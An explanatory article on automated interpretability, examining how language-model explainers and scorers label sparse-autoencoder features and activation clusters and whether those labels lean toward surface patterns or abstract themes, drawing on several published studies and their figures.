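# Do language models label discovered features and clusters by their surface? Bias in automated explanation and scoring

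## How features and clusters in a language model get their labels

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. Researchers split a model's internal activity into many units, collect the text on which each unit is active, and have a language model write a short phrase describing what that text has in common. This phrase is the unit's label, which researchers also call an explanation or an interpretation. They hope to see things that a model's output may not show. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), on which much later research builds, gives biased heuristics and deception as examples.

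Many labels name a word, a punctuation mark or a formatting pattern. The units may respond to those things, or the labelling process may be describing units that track meaning as if they tracked words. In the second case, someone searching the labels for a concept such as deception would not find it, even if the model had a unit for it.

### Neurons, features and clusters

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This list is the token's activation vector. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "stop" in "bus stop" differs from the vector for "stop" in "don't stop".

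*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one position in such a list, inside the part of a layer that works on each token separately. A neuron fires on a token when its number there is positive. Neurons were the obvious units to label, and OpenAI ran its procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early model.

Individual neurons are poor units to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase covers that mixture. The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Under this hypothesis, the combinations overlap, but the overlap does little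 harm because only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds activation vectors out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Bricken and colleagues write the result as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation vector for one token, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that token. The encoder half of the network computes the strengths from x, and the decoder half adds the directions back up. Training penalises the difference between the rebuilt vector and the original. It also penalises activity, so that nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token; some designs get the same effect by keeping only the k largest.

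*tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm*, a post on the Alignment Forum, breaks down the vector for the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w" into 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name. The "w" feature depends only on the token itself, while the other also depends on the word before it.

Nothing in this training refers to a human concept, so each feature is a numbered direction, and someone has to work out what it responds to.

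Clusters are another kind of unit. A researcher groups activation vectors that lie close together, either from many tokens or one per text, again without naming the groups. A feature has a strength on every token, and several features can be active on the same one, whereas in the simplest form of clustering, a cluster is a list of members and no token belongs to more than one. Dalvi and colleagues, whose definition Feldhus and Kopf follow, describe a concept as a meaningful group of words that share a linguistic relationship. A cluster of activations is a candidate for such a group, and the labeller has to find the relationship.

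These dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. At one minute per feature, labelling that dictionary would take a person about 130 years of full-time work. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for three places in every layer of five models in Google's Gemma 3 family, with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source labelling tools, compared human labels for 35 features with machine labels for 350.

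### The label-and-score loop

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) collected text that activated each feature, wrote a label for the feature, and then scored the label. To collect the text, they ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active.

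For each feature, they then showed forty activating passages, each thirty-two tokens long, to an explainer, the language model that writes the label (here Llama 3.1 70B). They marked the active tokens in the text and listed their activation strengths after each passage. One feature is active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200.

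Researchers then give a scorer, which is also a language model, the label and a fresh set of passages, only some of which activate the feature. The scorer predicts which ones do, with only the label as a guide. The researchers know the true activations, so they can measure how accurate the predictions are. Some scoring methods compare predicted and true activation strengths token by token, and others count correct answers about whole passages or marked words.

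Paulo and colleagues point out that bad labels are easy to filter out when scoring takes little compute, and that scores can also be used to tune the pipeline and train explainers. Any quirk in a score can therefore affect the labels that people read.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a unit is active on "all and only" the inputs that refer to some concept. The claim is false if the label is too broad and covers inputs that don't activate the unit, or too narrow and misses inputs that do. EleutherAI expresses the same idea with two classifier measures: recall, the share of activating text that a label picks out, and precision, the share of the text it picks out that is activating.

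EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has perfect recall because every activating passage contains the word, but poor precision because it also covers "bus stop" and "full stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Every passage that fits it activates the feature, but it misses "won't stop".

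The example came from a real neuron. In the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the machine-written explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later described the neuron as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and warned that overly broad explanations become a worse problem as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

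### Surface, abstract and context-dependent

A surface label is one that a reader can check from the characters, words or formatting alone. For example, a text search could apply "Words starting with 'anti-'", a label from Feldhus and Kopf. An abstract label describes meaning, intent or function, and can hold across many wordings. One example is backtracking, the revision of a plan after an obstacle. A label that names the word "wait" instead would be wrong for two sentences given in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026): "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without the word, and "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but does not express backtracking.

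A feature is context-dependent if its activity on a token depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token. EleutherAI devised a simple check for features that respond to a small set of tokens. It, places an activating token among nineteen tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, runs the sequence through the model, and tests whether the feature still fires. A feature for "stop" in any setting would still fire, but a feature for "stop" only after "don't" would almost always fail to, because a random token in front of "stop" is hardly ever "don't".

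A feature can depend on context without being abstract. The "stop" feature, for example, depends on context, but its correct label is a surface label.

| Possible label | Kind | Fit to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | Surface | Too broad: covers "the bus stop" |
| "Stop" after "don't" | Surface | Too narrow: misses "won't stop" |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Surface | Accurate |
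| Determination to carry on | Abstract | Covers "keep going", misses "don't stop the car here" |

The label in the last row is made up, but a fluent writer might produce something like it from a dozen passages about people who won't stop trying. It sounds more insightful than the accurate label but describes the feature less well. A surface label can therefore be better than a more abstract one.

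Real features have no known correct label to compare against. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, lists two machine-written labels for one feature in GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts", and GPT-4o mini produced "phrases related to stopping or cessation". The labels alone do not show which is better, but checking whether the feature activates on sentences with "ceased" or "came to a halt", and on others about bus stops, would provide strong evidence.

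Sorting labels by eye also gets difficult. The label about movement and return from Paulo and colleagues names two parts of speech and a meaning in the same breath. Wang and colleagues, who propose SAEs that encode whole spans of text instead of single tokens, needed a rule that a judge could apply to thousands of features, and theirs is one way to make the distinction testable. The judge is a language model. It reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature, all from different documents, without knowing which type of SAE the feature came from, and assigns one of three levels:

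- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
- Level 1: one surface rule, applied without regard to context, explains at least eight.
- Level 2: a single coherent idea, about meaning or function, accounts for six or more passages better than any other rule does.

A surface rule can refer to particular words or set phrases, to punctuation, markup or stock text, to named entities such as people and places, to grammar within a few words, or to how a programming command is spelled. The judge also records whether a surface rule alone would account for the whole pattern. A feature counts as high-level only if it reaches level 2 and no surface rule is sufficient. Related words nearly always appear in the passages, and they don't disqualify a feature unless they account for the whole pattern.

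This rubric usefully tests the rule against the passages and ignores how abstract the label sounds, but it has limitations. The judge is shown only activating passages, so for the "stop" feature it would find "stop" in all ten and assign level 1. That verdict is defensible, but the judge could not tell from those passages that the feature is inactive on "bus stop". The boundary is also partly a matter of convention. The rubric puts named entities on the surface side, while Feldhus and Kopf list names of capital cities among high-level semantic categories. And if language models favor one kind of description, a judge that is a language model may well favor it too.

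### Where a surface label can come from

The question is whether the pipeline produces surface labels more often than the units warrant. A surface label can come from the unit, the explainer or the scorer, and we would expect different observations in each case.

The unit may simply be lexical. If a feature fires on "stop" wherever it appears, then "the word 'stop'" is the right label. Such a feature still fires when the text is scrambled, but not on paraphrases that avoid the word. No abstract label would predict its activity better, so a stronger explainer wouldn't help. Any remedy has to change how researchers discover the units. Wang and colleagues take this view of ordinary SAEs, arguing that reconstructing single-token activations rewards details of wording and formatting along with meaning.

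OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. A label written from the activating text would be "full stops" in both cases, which is correct about the input but leaves out what the neuron does for the model. "Lexical" in this sense therefore describes when a unit is active, not necessarily what it is for.

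Suppose a feature fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", but the explainer labels it "the word 'stop'". The label omits the context that the feature depends on. The feature fails the scrambling check, which a feature for the bare word would pass. A person, a stronger model, or the same model shown different passages should be able to write a label that better predicts held-out activity. Activity on paraphrases that share no telling word with the label would be evidence that a feature tracks a concept.

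The scorer's influence is harder to see because it appears only when two labels for the same unit compete. Suppose the broad label "the word 'stop'" competes with the accurate label. If the non-activating passages are random text, hardly any of them contain "stop", so the broad label sorts the passages about as well as the accurate one does. A scorer may even do better with the broad label if it is easier to apply. The sign of this influence is a change in how the two labels rank when only the test changes. Adding hard negatives, which are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones (such as a passage containing "the bus stop"), should lower the broad label's score and leave the accurate label's score unchanged.

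These three explanations can all be true at once. A dictionary can contain many lexical features while the explainer gives surface labels to many of the other features and the scorer passes those labels. Any of the three would raise the count of surface labels, so the count alone can't separate them. Separating them takes experiments that vary the unit, the explainer or the scorer and hold the other two fixed. Labels that err in the other direction, like "determination to carry on", call for the same experiments, because the explainer may have named a theme that the feature doesn't track, or the scorer may have given a poor label too high a score.

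## What the explainer sees and how it is told to write

An explainer receives only instructions and a sample of text that activates the feature it describes. If it favours surface labels, the cause must lie in that text, the instructions, or the explainer's own tendencies. The setup of Paulo and colleagues is useful to examine because they varied several of its parts one at a time and because other researchers have reused it.

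### Forty short passages

Some features never reach the explainer because they don't fire in the recorded text. When Paulo and colleagues recorded 256-token stretches, 15% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B never fired. That share fell to 5% with 1,024-token stretches, and to 1% with 256-token stretches of text closer to the SAE's training data. Most of the missing features therefore seem to need particular subject matter more than long context.

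The explainer sees only 32 tokens at a time, and the active token can be anywhere among them. Later tokens cannot affect a feature's strength on an earlier one. If the active token is third, the explainer sees only two tokens of earlier context and 29 tokens that could not have contributed. If active tokens are spread evenly across the window, about half of the text the explainer sees comes after the active token.

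Suppose a feature is active when a character repeats a claim that an earlier paragraph has shown to be false. If the passages are too short to include that paragraph, the explainer would see forty ordinary claims. It must still write a label, and the most obvious thing the passages share may be a verb of speaking or a quotation mark. The abstract feature would then get a surface label, even if the explainer reasoned well from its evidence. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that are active over longer contexts, and they leave these "long-range" features to future work. Using longer passages would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer.

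They did change the passage length slightly and found no significant effect, with a median detection accuracy of 0.74 at both the standard length and another. In detection, the scorer picks out whole passages that activate the feature, while in fuzzing it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Random labels score about 0.51 on either. The unchanged median is only limited reassurance, because it would hardly move if one feature in twenty depended on distant text.

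*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses passages made up of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, so everything the explainer reads could have influenced the feature. Half the window is no longer taken up by later tokens, which can't affect the feature, but the explainer still doesn't see the earlier paragraph.

### Marks and instructions

Angle brackets mark the active tokens. In the prompt, Paulo and colleagues call these tokens special words and describe the listed strengths as a measure of importance. For the "don't stop" feature, "stop" is in brackets, but "don't" has no brackets or number, even though the feature would not activate without it. An explainer that relied on this markup alone would write "the word 'stop'".

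Removing the strengths made little difference, lowering median fuzzing accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75 and detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.73. Paulo and colleagues report no trial without the brackets, so the idea that brackets pull labels towards single words remains an inference from the format.

Paulo and colleagues give the explainer some instructions that favour surface labels and one that discourages them. They ask for a concise description of what the passages have in common, and they allow the explainer to ignore uninformative passages. A condition such as "only after a negation" takes extra words, and the easiest thing to find in common across forty passages is often a word or a part of speech. But they also tell the explainer to summarise the pattern rather than focus on examples of important tokens, which discourages a label such as "the word 'stop'".

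Their worked example goes further in that direction. Its three passages contain the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." An explainer that imitates this answer will look for a broader category that covers the phrases and then add a sentiment.

Published labels are often worded this way. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, drew a random sample of 25 labels for features in Gemma 2 2B. Twelve begin with "references to" or "terms related to". Only two name a particular word or phrase, "working on" and the programming keyword "namespace".

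A label's wording does not show what kind of feature it describes. Two of the labels from the earliest layer are "references to salt in various contexts" and "references to roofs or roofing materials". EleutherAI found that a substantial share of GPT-2's early-layer features fire on their tokens regardless of context, so a "salt" feature this early may well respond to the bare word. "References to salt" would fit that feature, but it would also fit one that fires on "sodium chloride". Counting surface labels by their phrasing would probably miss many lexical features, because the usual style makes them sound like topics.

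### Strong activations or all of them

A feature fires more strongly on some passages than on others, so researchers must choose which ones to show the explainer. Paulo and colleagues compared three choices on more than 500 features: the strongest activations, a random sample of all activations, and equal numbers from each decile (ten groups of equal size, ordered from weakest to strongest). They scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 where it did not fire.

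| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These figures are medians. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors. The score measures how well closeness to the label separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

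Labels written from the strongest activations were more concise and specific. They were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that do, especially those that activate it weakly. The differences between methods are small compared with the spread between features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83 for labels written from the strongest activations, and from 0.69 to 0.87 for labels written from examples sampled across deciles. Part of the advantage of wider sampling also comes from the test, which draws on the whole range of activations too. EleutherAI made the same point about a similar result of its own. Paulo and colleagues add that the gap would not appear if they scored labels only on the strongest activations, as many evaluations do.

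In one of their cases, a feature fires on the word "buffer". When the explainer saw only the strongest activations, its label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another in physical, chemical or digital settings. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a clumsier label that covers buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television series "Buffy". The clumsier label scored 0.93 on detection, and the first scored 0.74. The feature seems to respond at least partly to the letters "buff", which only the weaker activations revealed. In this case, the strongest activations led to a label that was too abstract, and wider sampling made it more literal and more accurate.

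For the other feature, by contrast, the strongest activations produced the better label. From them, the explainer wrote a label about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. That label scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From the whole range of activations, the explainer wrote that the tokens often stand near prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, which is close to guessing. Almost any forty passages of English share those properties, so the label doesn't identify the feature. This is the clearest case that Paulo and colleagues print of a surface label for a feature with a meaning.

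So the choice of passages can push a label either way. Gao and colleagues had already warned that random activations can create an "illusion" of interpretability, in which a reader quickly recognises a pattern that turns out to be too broad. Papers still differ in which passages they show the explainer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reused Paulo and colleagues' pipeline but showed GPT-4.1 only the forty strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed its explainers up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range.

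### More reasoning, more evidence, larger explainers

Paulo and colleagues had the explainer write out its reasoning before its explanation, which might help it look past the marked words, but this chain of thought did not improve its scores. The explainer lists up to five marked words and looks for a pattern in them, then notes what the wider text has in common, then forms a hypothesis. The fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73, and the embedding score fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

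EleutherAI saw a clearer harm in its earlier experiments, where its explainers tended to overthink, focused on extraneous information and wrote vaguer labels. The worked example in Paulo and colleagues' version suggests how this could happen. In it, the explainer first finds that the marked tokens are idioms and that the surrounding words have nothing in common. It then checks for anything it missed and adds the positive sentiment. An explainer that follows this example will add a theme on its second look, whether or not the feature tracks one. EleutherAI suspected that the size and compression of its models contributed, so newer explainers may behave differently.

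More passages help a little, up to a point. Median detection accuracy was 0.71 with ten passages, 0.74 with forty and 0.73 with sixty.

For some features, a different kind of evidence can matter more. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small model, that fires on function words and punctuation marks, with no pattern in the tokens before them. Given only the activating text, the explainer could either write a surface label or give up. EleutherAI then listed the words that the feature makes more likely to come next, which were "her", "she", "herself" and similar pronouns. The explainer revised its answer, and EleutherAI considers the true description to be that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. On average, extra information of this kind did not raise scores significantly. But a label about which words a feature promotes is of little help to a scorer that only checks where the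 feature is active, so an average of such scores is a poor guide to whether the extra information improved the labels.

The size of the explainer also matters, up to a point. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B had median scores of 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75 on both. Human-written labels for 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74. All three models date from 2024.

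If large explainers were overlooking concepts that people notice, we would expect human labels to score higher. They did on simulation, the correlation between predicted and true activations, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude, but not on fuzzing or detection. EleutherAI cautions that people do not write labels with these scores in mind, and that a label people find good may need a different test. The tie on fuzzing and detection could therefore mean that a larger model adds nothing, or that these scores don't measure what it adds. Paulo and colleagues measured accuracy without sorting the labels by kind, so two labels with the same score could be wrong in opposite directions.

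### Labels more abstract than the evidence

The "buffer" label was too abstract because the explainer saw too narrow a sample. Explainers also label features with themes when the sample points to a single word. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the best collection of examples in *SAEVerbalizer*, their attempt to produce labels without showing an explainer any text.

They take a feature's direction from the SAE's decoder and add it to the activations of a language model while that model reads a fixed prompt asking it to name a concept. At one layer, for each of the last four tokens of the prompt, they replace the activation vector h with

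h′ = h + α n v

where v is the feature's direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens, and α is a strength, normally 0.2. The model then completes the sentence, and the completion is the label. Without training, it almost never gave a sensible answer. Meng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the layers after that point on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and existing labels from Neuronpedia.

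They then compared some of the new labels with Neuronpedia's and checked both against the activating text. An explainer had written Neuronpedia's labels from each feature's strongest activations. They chose these cases to illustrate differences, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

| What the feature peaks on | Neuronpedia's label | Label from the direction |
|---|---|---|
| "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
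| "sometimes" | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
| "nasty" | describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty |
| "lively" | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |
| "gu" at the start of a word | Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |

The "forever" feature peaked on the same word in passage after passage, in varied contexts, but the explainer still wrote about lasting states. The "sometimes" and "nasty" labels have the same fault. Someone who searched Neuronpedia for features about permanence would find the "forever" feature and might believe that the model has a general concept of permanence. Both labels for "gu" describe the surface and differ only in wording. Even the new label for "lively" is too abstract, because the feature also peaks on that word in passages about debates and music.

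Meng and colleagues call labels written from activating text "superficial", meaning that they describe what the passages share rather than what the feature represents. Somewhat oddly, many of their corrections replace a label that names a theme with one that names a word.

The new labels are also not an independent check on the old ones. To select training pairs, Meng and colleagues had a language model judge Neuronpedia's labels, with instructions to look at the most active token and not to reward labels that only describe the topic of the sentence. A model trained on the labels that passed would lean towards literal answers anyway. The evidence against "lasting, enduring, eternal states" is the activating text, which comes from the top of the feature's activation range. The feature might also fire weakly on "eternal". One feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model, whose automatic label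 Grindrod reproduces, fires most strongly on "grow" and its inflections, and more weakly on words such as "rise" and "expand". If the "forever" feature does the same, its label is too broad but not baseless. Running the model on sentences that contain "eternal" and "permanent" would show whether it does.

Grindrod found a milder case in the same small model. The automatic label for one feature describes physical actions and states involving force or effort. The strongest activations included phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod concluded that the feature seems to fire on verbs that go with body parts. This pattern combines grammar and vocabulary, but the explainer described it as exertion, even though flaring nostrils takes little effort.

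### How often labels err in each direction

No study appears to have counted how many labels for a random sample of features are too literal and how many are too abstract, though several come close.

Before training their system, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the strongest activations showed no coherent pattern, so no label could have been right. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. That is a high error rate, but the sample is small. Sorting those 22 labels by the direction of the error would have provided a first estimate of the missing count. The count can't be recovered from their main results either, because those measure how often the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's (52.3% of the time for the best version on its general test set)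 and treat a broader or narrower version of the same concept as agreement. For example, "forever" counts as agreeing with "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

Other work measures whether labels are too broad, which is separate from whether they describe surface or meaning, since "the word 'stop'" and "the idea of stopping" can both be too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found that many features share a label and that the average label supplies only about 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used labels to decide which of two similar texts activated a feature. They were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 features with labels from the paper's new method and 31.67 with labels from a rival method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would give 25.

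*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting bad labels by direction. It describes a visual tool for diagnosing bad labels, which three interpretability researchers used on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers. Two of the possible diagnoses correspond roughly to the two directions. "Missed Syntax" means the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a common prefix, and "Missed Context" means they omit a shared topic, domain or tone.

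Kim and colleagues then assembled the 233 features that at least one of the researchers had diagnosed by hand, and one author re-diagnosed them with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Sixteen labels missed a surface pattern and eleven missed context. These counts don't support the idea that explainers mostly err towards the surface, but they are also weak evidence for the reverse, since 27 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven more than 40% of the time. The tool had also steered the researchers towards ambiguous features, so the 233 are not a random sample. Finally, the counts cover only what the labels left out, and a label that omits a prefix may have put either a theme or another surface pattern in its place.

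The totals for the whole dictionary are even less useful, because a classifier extended each researcher's diagnoses to features nobody had inspected, using as few as two examples of a category.

| Researcher | Missed a surface pattern | Missed context |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 731 |
| Second | 1,187 | 243 |
| Third | 820 | 590 |

They disagree about which error is more common, and Kim and colleagues call the distinction unreliable for single features. The three researchers did agree that the largest group of failures came from features with no coherent pattern, which made up 43% to 46% of the dictionary, and that explainer errors affected far fewer features, 5% to 9%. These results are much more favorable to explainers than those of Meng and colleagues, who found 22 bad labels out of 45, though the two studies used different models, dictionaries and explainers.

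The third researcher remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. If this is true of other people too, manual counts will understate how often labels miss a surface pattern, and reviewers will tend to accept a label like "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

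## How language models name clusters of activations

A researcher can rank passages by how strongly they activate a feature, mark the active tokens and test the label on new text. A cluster, however, may come with only a list of its members. The language model that names it is often given only the most frequent member words and a few sentences, and researchers often don't check whether the name predicts which other tokens belong to the cluster. This makes it hard to notice when a name describes only the tokens' surface or is too abstract.

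### How researchers find the clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used hierarchical clustering on BERT, an early language model from Google. Each token's activation vector starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, and stops at a number of clusters the researcher chooses, here 1,000. The order of the merges forms a tree, so some clusters are siblings. Clustering 200,000 vectors takes about 400 gigabytes of memory.

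K-means takes less computation. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. K-means works best when the clusters are roughly round.

A third method combines two algorithms, UMAP and HDBSCAN. UMAP compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. HDBSCAN then finds dense regions, which become the clusters, and leaves the tokens between them unnamed, as noise. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to every layer of nine models. The median share of tokens that fell into a cluster was 45%, declining from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones.

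The choice of tokens matters as much as the algorithm. Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 news sentences and removed function words such as "the", words that occurred once, and words that occurred more than ten times. That left about 210,000 tokens for 1,000 clusters, or 210 per cluster on average. A word with at most ten occurrences can't fill a cluster of that size, so the filter nearly rules out single-word clusters before naming begins. Specht and colleagues describe no such filter, and their clusters have names like "definite article" and "Prepositions and conjunctions". Comparing the number of surface names in the two studies would therefore provide little evidence about who or what wrote the names.

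### What people wrote

Three annotators labelled 279 clusters, chosen at random from the 1,000 in BERT's final layer. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 clusters meaningful. They could give a cluster several labels, so a group of country names might get a semantic label for countries and a lexical label for title case.

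They ended up with 174 distinct labels:

| Kind of label | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 152 | Ice hockey |
| Lexical | 11 | Title case |
| Morphological | 10 | Superlative adjective |
| Syntactic | 1 | First word of the sentence |

The 87% is a share of labels, not clusters, so it doesn't show how many clusters were about meaning. The semantic labels are narrow, and many will fit only one or two clusters, while "title case" can fit a great many. Dalvi and colleagues also used a computer to compare all 1,000 clusters with predefined categories, and in 229 of them at least 90% of the tokens shared a casing pattern. The guidelines told annotators to put semantics first and syntax second, so annotators would write semantic labels even for clusters that a surface rule explains equally well.

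Allowing two labels was a good decision, though most later naming prompts don't allow it. Place names in a newspaper are capitalized, so "title case" and "places in Germany" can both be true of every member of a cluster. An annotator who had to choose one would leave out the other. Recording both still doesn't show which property makes the vectors cluster. To find out, someone would have to put the names in lower case, run the model again and check whether the new vectors fall in the same cluster.

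Some clusters could not be named accurately without the surrounding sentences. Two sibling clusters both consisted of decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other held sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Anyone who saw only the numbers would have called both "decimal numbers".

Another cluster shows how an untested name can mislead. It contains "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues describe it as feminine roles and treat it as a sign of gender bias in BERT. One member is "housekeeping" in a headline about welfare staff who uncovered an error in disability benefits. "Family and household roles" would fit the words they list just as well and would not by itself suggest bias. Checking whether "uncle" and "butler" fall into the same cluster would help decide between the names.

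### Names for clusters of code

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) compared cluster names given by people and by a language model. They used K-means to cluster the activations of models trained on code, mainly CodeBERT. Computer science undergraduates labelled 500 clusters from token lists and example lines of code, and GPT-4o then labelled clusters too.

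The first prompts left out the lines of code. GPT-4o named a cluster of "<" signs "Opening Bracket", but the signs marked a constraint on a type. In Java, "<" can compare two numbers or enclose a type, as in `List<String>`, and the sign alone doesn't indicate which. GPT-4o gave a surface name because the prompt lacked the code, even though the cluster itself made a finer distinction.

Sharma and colleagues added the code and, later, worked examples. Their final prompt favors function in some names and surface form in others. One example gives the name "Buffer Manipulation" to the tokens "returnBuffer" and "concatBuffer". "Variable names ending in 'Buffer'" would fit those tokens equally well, so the example steers the model toward naming function rather than spelling. But another line of the prompt sets "Opening Parenthesis" as the label for "(", so a cluster containing only parentheses that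 open method calls would get that surface name regardless of the surrounding code.

An expert then judged the results and found 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels acceptable. The expert preferred GPT-4o's semantic tags to the human ones in 83.2% of cases, but its syntactic labels in only 38.4%. We would expect this gap if the language model were better at themes than at form, but the evidence is weak. Only one person judged the labels, and the questions identified which set came from GPT-4o. The remaining 61.6% of syntactic cases include ties as well as wins for the human label. GPT-4o also wrote three to five tags per cluster, and the questionnaire required three really good tags for a win, which favours longer lists.

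More importantly, the expert rated how well a label described a cluster while looking at that cluster. Nobody tested whether the labels could predict which tokens belonged. A reader can easily prefer the label "Buffer Manipulation" even when the tokens are grouped because they contain the letters "Buffer".

Sharma and colleagues searched for shared letters without using a language model. They found a common prefix in about a third of the 350 clusters from CodeBERT's final layer, and a common suffix in nearly as many. Comparing those matches with GPT-4o's labels would show how often a label leaves out a surface pattern that a simple program can find.

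### Twenty tokens and four contexts

The naming prompt that Specht and colleagues print in full is a good example of how little a namer may have to work with. They use Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Its prompt says that the tokens cluster together in a model's activation space, and then gives:

- up to 20 of the cluster's most frequent tokens
- the ten tokens that the full model most often predicts next
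- up to four example sentences, each cut off at the member token

Mistral must reply with a name of two to six words for what the tokens have in common. Under the guidelines, names for word fragments, such as plural endings, should give the fragments' grammatical function, and names should not be vague.

This is enough to identify word lists, parts of speech, and some uses of nearby context. The sentences end at the token, unlike the passages that Paulo and colleagues used for features. The predicted tokens can also reveal a role that isn't apparent from the members. For instance, if a cluster of full stops were always followed by capitalised names, the predictions would show it.

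The prompt is much less suited to a concept that can be worded in many ways. Each cluster has at least 50 members, so the four sentences in the prompt cover at most 8% of them. Suppose a cluster contains tokens from sentences where a speaker takes back a claim. Its most frequent tokens might be "that", "was" and "not". Mistral would have to find the retraction in four truncated sentences, some of which may end before it becomes clear. "Auxiliary verbs and function words" would be a much easier answer, and it would correctly describe the frequent tokens.

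The prompt also includes no tokens from outside the cluster, so Mistral has to choose a distinctive name, as the guidelines require, without any neighbouring clusters for comparison. Mistral gave the name "Common English words" to several clusters in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and a model trained from it, despite the warning about vagueness.

Specht and colleagues call these names hypotheses for inspection. They find the clusters and measure similarity between layers and models without using the names, so a bad name cannot affect those results. It can still mislead someone who uses it to interpret the results.

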